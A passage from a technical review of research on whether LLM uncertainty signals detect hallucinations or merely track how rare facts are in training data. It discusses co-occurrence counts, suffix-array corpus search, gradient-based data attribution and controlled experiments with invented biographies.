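In some settings, frequency is a very weak predictor of hallucination. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts, to phrases in 272 hospital discharge summaries. They define a hallucination as a code that does not exist in the catalogue. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its hallucination rate was statistically significant but tiny (−0.039), and the frequency of the phrase had no significant correlation with hallucination.

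This is weaker evidence against a role for rarity than it appears. Born and colleagues counted concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in pretraining data. Kandpal and colleagues found that counts for trivia questions agree closely across five general training corpora (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), but nobody has shown that counts from hospital notes agree with those from training corpora. A model also needs to have seen a concept next to its SNOMED number to produce a valid code, and doctors write "hypertension" without the number. A standard correlation can also understate a real trend when a few concepts have very high counts.

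The definition also leaves out most of the errors. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the exact phrases to code, 45% of its codes were right, about 14% did not exist, and the remaining 41% were real codes for the wrong concept. The correlation does not cover this last group. Born and colleagues also did not measure the models' uncertainty.

*HalluLens* (2025) tested whether models would accept invented entities as real. Acceptance was lowest for places of medium frequency and higher for both rare and common ones, so the relationship does not always run in one direction.

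*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used a multiple-choice benchmark that kept each question and its right answer fixed and varied the popularity of the wrong options. Across 22 open models, accuracy fell from 45% when the chosen option was obscure to 3% when it was famous, but average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. Much of the fall in accuracy comes from the test's design, because most right answers were obscure and several versions required the wrong options to be more popular than the right one.

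Overall accuracy is a fairer measure of the effect. On one of the four datasets, Llama 3 8B scored 44.9% when the wrong options were random and 45.5% when they were more popular than the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. Popular wrong options lowered the accuracy of these two stronger models, but by far less than the fall from 45% to 3% suggests.

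In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to detect a larger share of false sentences when their subjects were more popular. They had the model rewrite 26,803 true sentences so that each contained a plausible falsehood, then asked it to judge whether sentences contained misinformation. It detected 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58.2% when it first reasoned step by step. Across 20 groups of sentences sorted by popularity, the rank correlation between a group's popularity and the share of its false sentences that the model detected was 0.574.

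A detector of rarity would instead flag more of the false sentences about obscure subjects. The model here seems to recall the facts and compare them with the sentence, which requires knowing them. However, this method checks knowledge and does not measure uncertainty. Averaging over groups also hides most of the variation between individual sentences.

The false sentences were also unusual, because the model wrote them on request. When Kadotani and colleagues blanked out the false detail and asked the model to fill the gap, it produced the same falsehood only 3.17% of the time, so few of these sentences contain mistakes that the model would make unprompted. For each level of popularity, the study reports how often the model caught falsehoods, but not how often it wrongly flagged true sentences.

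### False alarms on rare truths

In the biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled, about 15% of the units of text were false. At the threshold that best balanced missed errors against false alarms, token probabilities from Llama 3 8B flagged 74% of the false units, but only 18% of the flagged units were false. These figures imply that the score also flagged about 60% of the true units. Focus, the method that corrects for rare words, flagged 66% of the false units and about 19% of the true ones.

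The breakdown of false alarms is by entity type and position in the sentence, so it doesn't give separate rates for rare and common entities. Rarity is a plausible cause, because biographies are full of names, but some of the examples don't fit that explanation. In one passage, Focus gave high uncertainty to "American" and the film title *A Bronx Tale*, although both were correct and "American" is a common word.

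Position in a sentence is correlated with both accuracy and confidence, independently of the subject's fame. The share of false text rose from 9% in the first six words of a sentence to 36% in the last six. Detection based on token probability nevertheless produced more false alarms near the start of sentences and missed more errors near the end. A sentence can begin in many acceptable ways, so a true opening can look uncertain even if its subject is famous.

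Ni and colleagues' results for correct answers are the closest to a direct test of rare truths. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, confidence in correct answers tended to be higher for more popular subjects, though the partial correlations were mostly weak, ranging from 0.002 to 0.24. This implies that a detector with a fixed threshold would flag correct answers about obscure subjects somewhat more often. The correlations do not show how much more often, because most correct answers received high confidence and the number that fall below a threshold depends on where it is set.

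### Shared causes and noisy counts

If models fail to learn some facts because they are rare in the training data, and answer questions about them wrongly, then popularity and accuracy will correlate. Confidence will correlate with both, whether it depends only on the model's knowledge of a fact or only on the fact's rarity. To separate these explanations, researchers need facts that are rare but learned, or common but not learned. A correlation over a whole test set mixes these facts with the far more numerous ones that are either common and learned or rare and not learned.

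Partial correlations remove the effect of popularity only as far as the measure of popularity is accurate. If A is accuracy, C is confidence and P is the measured popularity, the partial correlation is

r(A, C given P) = [r(A,C) − r(A,P) × r(C,P)] / √[(1 − r(A,P)²) × (1 − r(C,P)²)]

If accuracy and confidence each have a correlation of 0.6 with true training frequency and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If page views have a correlation of 0.7 with true frequency, their correlation with both accuracy and confidence is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The partial correlation between accuracy and confidence, controlling for page views, is then 0.22. Confidence would seem to contain information about errors beyond rarity, although in this example it contains none.

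The same problem affects the comparison between token probability and the subject's popularity. Token probability may have an advantage partly because it reflects training frequency, through the model's own exposure, better than a count of Wikipedia editions does. That count only weakly matches counts in training text. If the popularity measure had a correlation of 0.9 with true frequency, the leftover correlation in the example would shrink from 0.22 to 0.10. Counting words and entities in the training text itself is one way to get closer to such a measure.

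## Searching the training data: occurrence counts and data attribution

If a developer has published a model's training text, researchers can search it instead of relying on page views. They can ask whether the subject of a claim occurs there, whether any document states the claim, and whether any document influenced the model's output. The answers often differ.

### Counting a phrase in trillions of tokens

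Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools sort the text once, in advance, into a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position in the text to the end. "To be or not to be" has six words and therefore six suffixes, which sort alphabetically as follows:

| Rank | Suffix | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | be | 6 |
| 2 | be or not to be | 2 |
| 3 | not to be | 4 |
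| 4 | or not to be | 3 |
| 5 | to be | 5 |
| 6 | to be or not to be | 1 |

All the suffixes that begin with "to be" are adjacent, at ranks 5 and 6, so the phrase occurs twice. The index stores only the suffixes' starting positions, sorted alphabetically by suffix. To find a phrase, the program checks whether it comes before or after the middle suffix in the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. About 42 halvings narrow 4.6 trillion positions down to one. One search finds the start of the block of matching suffixes, another finds its end, and the length of the block is the count.

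*Infini-gram* (2024) scaled this method up to a trillion tokens, for phrases of any length. A sample query in infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation counts 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" in RedPajama, a public training corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used the same index to highlight the parts of a model's response that appear word for word in its training text. A single search finds the longest match from a given starting point in the response. If the training text doesn't contain the whole response from that point on, the search ends where it would have been in the sorted list, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest opening with it. The system covers 3.2 billion documents and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

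The index for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, takes up about 28 terabytes, or 7 bytes per token, according to *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reduces the storage with a compressed index. Getting access to the training text is harder, because the developers of most commercial models keep it secret. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models who wrote particular academic papers and used citation counts as a stand-in for training frequency. Hallucination rates were lower for papers with more citations, across models and disciplines. A citation usually lists a paper's authors next to its title, so citation counts may track how often the fact appears in the training text more closely than page views do.

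### Phrase counts against token probability

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether phrase counts in the training data predict errors. They used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens of the RedPajama dataset, apart from a small set of copyrighted books. The models answered questions from memory in TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and from a supplied passage in CoQA. An answer counted as hallucinated if it did not exactly match a reference answer. Because this rule also rejects correct answers worded differently, they repeated the analysis with a looser rule based on overlapping wording.

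For each question, they averaged the counts of all its phrases of a given length, from one to five tokens. They did the same for the one- and two-token phrases in each answer, and also counted the whole answer. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, picked out key phrases from the questions, which they counted too. A second kind of score used the counts to estimate how predictable each token is from the few before it:

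score = average of log( count of phrase / count of phrase without its last token )

This is a token probability from a very simple language model that does nothing but count. (Zhang and colleagues added a tiny constant to both counts to avoid dividing by zero.)

On all three question sets, the log-probability that the RedPajama model gave to its own answer predicted errors better than any count-based feature. Counts from the question predicted errors only weakly on TriviaQA and NQ-Open (AUROC about 0.6) and not at all on CoQA. On TriviaQA, questions that the model answered correctly had slightly higher scores for three-token phrases. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000027), but the two groups overlapped heavily.

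Counts from the answers followed a less regular pattern. Very frequent answers were often wrong, because many were stock phrases or repeated fragments of the prompt. Among less frequent answers, those with higher counts were more likely to be right. On CoQA, the frequency of the whole answer was strongly associated with an exact match to the reference. This association was noticeably weaker under the looser rule, so some of it probably reflects how the answers were worded.

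Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers to separate right from wrong answers, on sets with equal numbers of each. The table gives the accuracy of a small decision tree for the 7B model, with the standard deviation over five random splits.

| Question set | Answer log-probability only | With raw counts added |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% ± 2.6 | 78.1% ± 2.6 |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% ± 7.6 | 72.7% ± 5.7 |
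| CoQA | 71.2% ± 1.2 | 72.8% ± 1.0 |

The seemingly large improvement on NQ-Open is not robust. A single cutoff on log-probability reached 64.2% accuracy there, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points, so the tree without counts was a poor baseline. Variation this large is typical of test sets with only a few dozen answers. Replacing the raw counts with the predictability score lowered the tree's accuracy to 55.2%. The larger set of features also included the log-probability of the question, so counts may not explain all of any gain in accuracy.

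Counts helped on NQ-Open partly by identifying replies that copied the prompt's format, which is unrelated to knowledge. When asked when the Tower of London was finished, for example, the model replied "Q:". The count for this two-token string falls in a narrow range, so a decision tree can pick out such replies. With the 3B model, which Zhang and colleagues graded by the looser rule, adding raw counts lowered the small tree's accuracy on NQ-Open from 60.2% to 55.1%.

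These results are evidence against the idea that uncertainty only measures phrase rarity. If token probability predicted errors only because it reflected how rare the phrases were, measuring their rarity directly should work at least as well, but it worked much worse. However, this argument assumes the counts are a good measure of how much the model has read about a question, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

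One reason is that an average can hide the rare part of a question. An example from Zhang and colleagues is the question of which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, published on 21 February 1848. In RedPajama, "21, 1848" occurs 4,649 times, "for the Communist" 56,306 times and "Manifesto", which is three tokens long, 1.6 million times. The average of these counts is about 559,000, and it would hardly change if the date were absent from the corpus.

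Exact-phrase counts are also a poor test of whether a corpus covers a subject. In NQ-Open, 44% of five-token phrases and 55% of GPT-4o's key phrases never occur in the corpus. The missing phrases include "completion of tower of london" and "ubuntu project founder", although a corpus of this size almost certainly discusses both subjects. Zhang and colleagues did not count paraphrases.

Most importantly, separate counts for the question and the answer don't show whether the two occur together. Answer probability and Kandpal and colleagues' measure of how often a fact occurs both depend on the question and answer together. Token probability could therefore still be tracking rare facts, or weak associations between subject and answer. The experiment makes rare wording an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out the other two. Exact counts are also useful for building test sets in which true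 and false claims are equally frequent, which provide a stronger test than a correlation.

### Counting entities instead of strings

"Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or an American football team, and a sentence can refer to the team without naming it. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems by labelling entity mentions throughout the English Wikipedia. They then trained 12 small models on the labelled text. Each entity has a unique identifier. Hyperlinks supply some of the labels, an automatic system labels other names, and a second system links phrases such as "the team" to the entity they refer to. The index covers 10.5 million chunks of text and about 400 million mentions. It also records when the model saw each chunk, so researchers can find every training step that included a mention of a given entity.

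In a comparison on 1,000 entities, this index found more correct mentions than name searches for 66% to 80% of the entities. More than 97% of the chunks it returned were relevant, even when it returned many. The share fell to 84% for searches on the exact standard name and to 27% for searches that ignored capitalization and included nicknames. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the relevance. Adding nicknames made name searches worse overall, so a longer list of search terms doesn't solve the problem.

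Using these cleaner counts, Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of chunks mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy on PopQA better than the number mentioning either one, and better than page views. Increasing model size improved accuracy mainly for subject-answer pairs that appeared together in at least 100 chunks.

Frequency still did not fully determine what a model learned. Between checkpoints, the largest model learned about 8% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in only 1 to 10 chunks, and forgot about 5% of those whose subject and answer had appeared together in more than 1,000. Among the more frequent facts, the ones it answered correctly tended to come from text that named both entities explicitly. Such mismatches between frequency and knowledge could help researchers tell whether a detector tracks rarity or missing knowledge,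 but the study did not measure the models' uncertainty.

The closest Gottesman and colleagues came was to test whether models would repeat a false statement from the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome". Models were most likely to drop the original answer when it had rarely appeared with the subject in the training data. They were also more likely to adopt a false answer that had rarely appeared with the subject. These models have at most a billion parameters and answer only about 7% of PopQA correctly, so the pattern may not hold for larger models.

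Min and colleagues' system, QuCo-RAG, uses entity counts instead of the model's own uncertainty to decide when the model should look something up in Wikipedia. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the entities in the question occur in OLMo 2's pretraining text, and retrieves documents if the average is below 1,000. A small model then breaks each sentence of the answer into claims of the form (subject, relation, object). If a claim's subject and object never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the pretraining text, the system retrieves documents about the subject and relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

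One test question asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title was rare, so the system retrieved documents, and OLMo 2 named the right director, Xawery Żuławski, but made up a mother called Anna Żuławski. Because the director's name and hers never occurred near each other in the pretraining text, the system searched again, which led to the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. DRAGIN, a rival system that relies on the model's entropy and attention, assigned low uncertainty to a made-up director.

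On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, OLMo 2 7B gave exactly correct answers to 20.1% of questions on its own and 32.7% with QuCo-RAG. The best rival method reached 25.3%. QuCo-RAG also improved results for models whose training text is secret. GPT-5-chat's score rose from 50.1% to 59.7% when QuCo-RAG used OLMo 2's pretraining text in place of GPT-5-chat's own.

The systems differ in more than how they detect errors, so this comparison doesn't show that counts detect errors better than uncertainty does. QuCo-RAG retrieved about twice as often as DRAGIN and FLARE (which retrieves when token probability is low). It also left the suspect name out of its search queries, whereas the other two systems searched for the invented director in the example above. More retrieval alone doesn't explain the result, since a system that retrieved after every sentence scored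 only 21.1%.

If uncertainty tracked rarity, FLARE and DRAGIN would search more often when a question involved rare entities. FLARE searched less often, averaging 0.97 searches per question when the entities never occurred in the pretraining text and 1.37 when they averaged more than 5,000 occurrences. DRAGIN averaged 1.26 and 1.25. Answers about frequent entities tended to be longer, which gives a system more opportunities to search. Dividing the counts by the number of sentences in the answers from the system that searched after every sentence adjusts for this. FLARE then made 0.21 searches per sentence for entities that never occurred and 0.25 for frequent ones, and DRAGIN made 0.28 and 0.23. On these questions, neither uncertainty signal depended strongly on the rarity of the entities. The frequencies are averaged over the entities in each question, though, so a question about an obscure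 film can fall in the frequent group if it also names a famous city.

Counting entity pairs also misses many false sentences. Min and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from each of two question sets and had GPT-5.2 mark the false sentences. The co-occurrence check caught 47% of them in one set and 52% in the other. In 59% and 68% of the misses, the two entities occurred together but the answer stated the wrong relation between them. Requiring the subject, relation and object to appear in the corpus as one exact phrase raised the detection rates to 77% and 81%, but increased the number of searches by 39% to 51%. Because the sample contained only wrong answers, the analysis doesn't show how many true sentences these checks would flag.

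### Documents that support a claim and documents that influence it

Two entities can appear on the same page without any mention of how they are related, so a co-occurrence count can't establish that a document states a claim. A word-for-word match can't establish this either. OLMoTrace finds the phrase "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" in OLMo's training text, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating such matches as supporting evidence or as causes of the output. *DataDignity* (2026) uses a made-up encyclopedia to test methods for finding supporting documents. It includes decoys on the same topic that lack the facts needed for the answer, because a method that recognises only the topic would otherwise appear to find support.

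Influence is a different matter again. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared methods of finding support and influence for a model with 8 billion parameters. Its training text, C4, contains 365 million passages. Their influence method, TrackStar, uses gradients. The gradient for a piece of text is a list of numbers that describes how a training step on that text would change each of the model's parameters. If a passage and a claim would change them in similar ways, training on the passage should make the claim more probable:

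influence(passage, claim) = g(passage) · g(claim)

Here g is the gradient after it has been compressed, corrected for parameters that tend to have large values, and rescaled to length one. The score is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, gives more weight to rare words, and uses no information from the model. For 5,415 facts, they used another model to judge whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

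| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Plain text search (BM25) was much better at finding support, and TrackStar was much better at finding influence. BM25's mistakes don't fully explain the difference. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labelled as stating the fact raised its probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices. However, influence was measured with an extra step at the end of training, which shows what a passage would add to the finished model, not what the model would have lacked without it. If the model learned a fact early, another passage may change little.

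Many of the influential passages shared only a name with the claim. For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the passages TrackStar selected stated the fact, and another 40% mentioned at least part of one entity's name. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may be guessing from associations, such as between first names and nationalities. The influential passages stated the fact more often for models that were larger or had trained longer. A small or undertrained model's confidence may therefore depend more on such associations than on how often the claim appears in its training data.

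### Where stated confidence comes from

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used a similar method to test whether a model's stated confidence depends more on training examples about the question's content or on examples that merely contain the language of confidence. For each question, they used BM25 to retrieve ten documents similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a probability and the model's reply. They then used gradients to compare the influence of each content document with that of each confidence document.

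Content documents had more influence in about 44% of comparisons for OLMo 2 13B, 59% for OLMo 2 7B and 54% for the older OLMo 7B. Xia and colleagues conclude that models, and the 13B model in particular, may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. If so, such a model's stated confidence would partly track a style of writing rather than falsehood or rarity. For the 13B model, but not the smaller ones, content documents had relatively more influence when the answers were right.

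The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because removing the stated confidence number from the calculation hardly changed the results. The ratio of wins for content to wins for confidence went from 0.78 to 0.75 for the 13B model, and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo 2 7B. The measure may therefore reflect how strongly the documents affect the question, answer and instructions, rather than what made the model write 0.9 instead of 0.5. Xia and colleagues instead treat the small change as a sign of robustness.

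Xia and colleagues searched Dolma 1.7 for pretraining documents for all three models, but Min and colleagues list a different collection as OLMo 2's pretraining text, so some of the documents retrieved for OLMo 2 may not have been part of its training. The models rank in the same order in the results from post-training data, which don't have this problem.

### One claim through all three questions

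Chang and colleagues' model completed the sentence "Victoria Park is located in the following country" with "United Kingdom", which was counted as wrong because the answer key listed Australia.

The subject, "Victoria Park", certainly occurs in the training text. A suffix array could count the name in C4, but the total would combine parks in London, Australia and elsewhere. Counting how often any one park appears would require linking each mention to a particular park, as LMEnt does with its entities.

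A passage in C4 also supports the claim. It describes Victoria Park in London's East End, with 86 hectares of meadows, trees and gardens. The passage never uses the words "United Kingdom", so an exact search for the claim would miss it, as would a search for the two names together. The model that Chang and colleagues used to judge support classified the passage as supporting the claim, which requires inferring that a park in London is in the United Kingdom.

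TrackStar ranked this passage first in estimated influence among the 365 million in C4. Nobody checked the estimate by retraining the model without the passage, but the ranking suggests that the model drew on a relevant source.

The answer to all three questions is yes, and the claim is true of the London park. But a detector that accepted the claim would be marked as missing an error. Of the 1,592 answers from Chang and colleagues' model that were marked wrong, 28.5% had a supporting passage among TrackStar's top ten, and many of those supported answers turned out to be acceptable alternatives. So some apparently confident errors on such tests are mistakes in the answer key.

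A model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact. The same model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. If the model guessed the city from the first name, a detector of missing knowledge would have good reason to flag the answer, even though it was correct.

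## Training experiments that set frequency and correlation by design

In published text, a fact's frequency correlates with other factors, such as how famous its subject is and how easily a model could guess the answer. Researchers can avoid this by writing the training text themselves and inventing every person in it. They then know how often each fact appears, which answers a model could guess from a name, and which people the model has never encountered.

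### Invented biographies

The usual procedure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that gives each person in a population a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject studied, employer and place of residence. To write a biography, a program picks a person, chooses a sentence template for each attribute (such as "[name] is a native of [city]"), fills in the details and shuffles the six sentences.

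No attribute follows from any other, so a model can't work out the answers by reasoning. Zucchet and colleagues also keep some templates for each person out of training and test the model only on those, so to do well it has to store the fact and not just the wording of a sentence.

The method also gives an exact baseline loss for a model that knows nothing about individuals. Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. A model that has learned only this will spread its probability evenly, and its average loss on birthplaces will be ln 100, or 4.61. A lower loss means the model has learned something about particular people. A higher loss on people who were not in the training text means it is confidently wrong about them.

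### Changing the share of facts that appear once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used controlled training text to test the relationship behind Kalai and Vempala's bound, in which more singletons mean more hallucinations unless the model is miscalibrated. They repeated each fact a random number of times drawn from a Pareto distribution, so a few facts were very frequent and many were infrequent. They varied the singleton rate by changing the shape of the distribution.

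The first models were bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, in that order. After "Drama", such a model has no information about the film, so it may add the year of a different one. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. At a singleton rate of 100%, the bound permits a hallucination rate as low as 50% only if miscalibration is at least 50 percentage points. Miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate.

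Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 models, which are small by current standards, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. With fewer singletons, the models learned faster and hallucinated less. But the size of the training sample was fixed, so fewer singletons also meant fewer people and more repetition of each. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of singletons from that of repetition in general.

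Miao and Kearns also changed the hallucination rate without changing the original training sample. With a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. The smaller T5 model then hallucinated about 40% less, although its miscalibration increased and its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Miao and Kearns suggest that the model shifted probability towards statements it had learned well. Because they measured hallucination in freely generated text, the model could lower its hallucination rate by writing about familiar people more often, which would not help a user who asks about an unfamiliar person.

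In the GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns did not test any detectors. Their miscalibration measure compares the model's probabilities with the frequencies of whole groups of statements, so it can't show whether confidence separates individual true claims from false ones.

### Confidence about people absent from training

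Zucchet and colleagues followed a 44-million-parameter model through training and found three phases. The model first quickly learned how common each attribute value was. Its performance then plateaued at the level it could reach without knowing facts about individuals, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The model learned those facts only after the plateau.

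They also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training text. Shortly after the plateau, its loss on these people rose above the no-knowledge level. In learning to give definite answers about familiar names, the model had also started giving them about new ones, which the ideal memorising model in the theory does not do.

The real model was still less confident about new people than about familiar ones. Its most likely token had a lower probability on average, and its entropy was higher. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that hallucinations of this kind are detectable "to some extent", but they don't report an AUROC.

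Everyone in the training text appeared equally often in this experiment, so the gap in confidence is between people who were present and people who were absent. It doesn't show how confident the model would be about a rare person whose details it had learned. Another experiment by Zucchet and colleagues included such people. Of 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" had eight times the weight of the others in the training text. The model answered confidently and correctly about the celebrities, but its accuracy on the other 120,000 people, who were all equally rare, was only about 50%. It had learned some of their details and not others. Comparing its confidence on learned and unlearned details would show whether confidence tracks what the model has learned when rarity is fixed. Zucchet and colleagues used this model to study fine-tuning and did not make the comparison.

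### Surnames that predict birthplaces

In the main experiment in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, each person in the training text also appears about equally often, but how well a surname predicts the person's attributes varies. The researchers generated 20,000 fictional people, wrote 50 differently worded texts about each of the first 10,000, and trained GPT-2-style models on them from scratch. They then fine-tuned the models on 30 questions and answers about each of the first 5,000 people.

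A coefficient ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correlation. Each surname has its own assigned value for an attribute, much as surnames ending in "kov" are often linked to Russian birthplaces. With probability ρ, a person gets the value assigned to the surname. Otherwise the program picks a value at random from the whole list. If there are K possible cities, then

share of people born in their surname's city = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

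With 100 cities and ρ = 0.9, this is 90.1%.

The researchers tested perplexity, two forms of entropy, a score based on the model's attention patterns, and linear probes on its activations. Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but their AUROCs fell sharply as ρ approached 0.9. The same happened when the researchers continued training an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on a mixture of web text and biographies.

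The association doesn't have to involve names. In a further test, the researchers linked one attribute, profession, to a fixed way of wording the question. Perplexity's AUROC was close to 1 without this link and fell sharply when the link was strong.

They also tried to train models to refuse by adding questions about unseen people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the answer. They then tested the models on 5,000 known people and 5,000 other unknown people with similar names. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions correctly about known ones. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not prevent this.

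In a more detailed analysis, one mid-sized model gave almost no wrong answers about known people. Nearly all of its lost accuracy came from saying "I don't know" when it should have answered. The surname pattern made it harder for the model to tell known people from unknown ones, but rarely led it to give a known person a false birthplace.

### What the detectors had to tell apart

The AUROC tests compare people who were in the training text with people who were not. For the models trained from scratch, the "factual" examples were birthplace questions about 2,000 people from the training text. The "hallucinated" examples were questions about new people, whom the researchers created by changing the middle names of the original 2,000. For SmolLM2, they used 2,000 people from the fine-tuning data and 2,000 random people outside it.

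All the new people had a training frequency of zero at every value of ρ, so a program that looked up full names in the training text would always have an AUROC of 1. The detectors' AUROCs fell, so the detectors can't simply have been measuring how rare each person was. They also weren't detecting falsehood as the test defined it, because every answer about a new person counted as a hallucination at every value of ρ. Raising ρ strengthened the association between surname and birthplace, but it also made the surname and the city appear together more often, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

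Calling these answers false is also questionable. The new people have no birthplaces, so no answer about them could be true. If the researchers had assigned them birthplaces by the same rule as everyone else, about 90% of guesses based on surname would have been right at ρ = 0.9. A model with 90% confidence in those guesses would be well calibrated, and a detector of likely errors should leave most of them unflagged. The experiment shows that the detectors have trouble separating recalled facts from good guesses. This is a serious weakness if users want only claims that the model has evidence for, but it differs from failing to flag answers that are usually wrong.

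Even for an ideal model, the gap in entropy between new and memorised people would shrink as ρ rises. With 100 cities, the model's entropy for a new person would be 4.61 at ρ = 0, 2.97 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.78 at ρ = 0.9. For a memorised person, it would always be 0. A detector could still separate the two groups perfectly at ρ = 0.9, but a little uncertainty about some of the memorised people would be enough to make the groups overlap. At ρ = 1, the entropy would be 0 for everyone, and the surname would give the right answer for any new person generated by the same rule.

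### Why generalising makes a model confident about strangers

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* also argues mathematically that confidence-based detection must fail in models that generalise well. The argument replaces the language model with kernel regression, which predicts the value at one point from the values at similar training points. In this analogy, people with the same surname are similar points.

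Every point has a label of +1 or −1. One region covers a fraction of about ρ of the space. In half of that region, each point's label is +1 with 99% probability, and in the other half it is −1 with 99% probability. In the rest of the space, the two labels are equally likely at every point, so the model can learn them only by memorising each point. The detector uses the magnitude of a prediction as the model's confidence and flags the prediction if that magnitude is below a fixed cutoff.

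The average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the positive half of the predictable region, −0.98 in the negative half and 0 in the coin-toss region. The table shows how confident three kinds of model become with enough training data.

| Model | Memorised points in the coin-toss region | New points in the predictable region | New points in the coin-toss region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooths out individual exceptions | about 0 | about 0.98 | about 0 |
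| Memorises points and ignores their neighbours | close to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorises points and also learns the pattern | 1 | about 0.98 | about 0 |

The smoothing model mistakenly assigns no confidence to coin-toss points from its training data and very high confidence to new points in the predictable region. The pure memoriser assigns confidence only to its training points, which makes detection trivial, but it can't generalise at all. It resembles the memorising model in Kalai and colleagues' proof.

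The last model in the table is the closest to a real language model, which stores individual facts and learns general patterns. It fits every training point exactly and still predicts new points well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Its confidence at new points in the predictable region stays at about 0.98, so a detector with any cutoff below that will not flag these predictions.

The argument connects to language models because very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under certain conditions. The researchers also trained small networks on this problem and found that detection got worse as the predictable region grew.

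The theorem has the same problem with its labels as the biography experiment. If the new points follow the same pattern as the old ones, the confident predictions are right 99% of the time, yet the theorem labels them all hallucinations because the points were not in the training data. The theorem also doesn't cover cutoffs above 0.98. The model in the last row gives its training points a confidence of exactly 1, so with unlimited data a cutoff of 0.99 could still separate them from new points, though in practice the gap may be too small to use. The argument explains why confidence is poor evidence that a model has seen a fact, but it doesn't prove that confident answers are often false.

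### Associations in real models

The test on real models uses answers that can be right or wrong. The researchers put questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, to GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model ten times per question and took its most common answer. Nobody knows the value of ρ for real training text, so they estimated the strength of the association from Wikipedia:

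J = (articles that mention both the question's entities and the answer's) / (articles that mention either)

If 100 articles mention one entity, 50 mention the other and 30 mention both, J is 30/120, or 0.25. The researchers sorted the answers into five groups by this score.

Stated confidence and agreement between the ten answers both rose with co-occurrence. This alone doesn't show that association causes confident errors, because the averages appear to include correct answers, which may also be more common when co-occurrence is high. The detection results are stronger evidence. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector became worse at separating right from wrong answers as co-occurrence rose. In the group with the highest co-occurrence, most were barely better than chance.

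One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong society was 0.0785, compared with 0.0099 for the right one. The researchers think that a general association between the profession and the society overrode a fact about Adve that the model had probably encountered in training. They did not reword the question to check whether the model could produce the right answer, so it may have guessed because it had not learned the fact.

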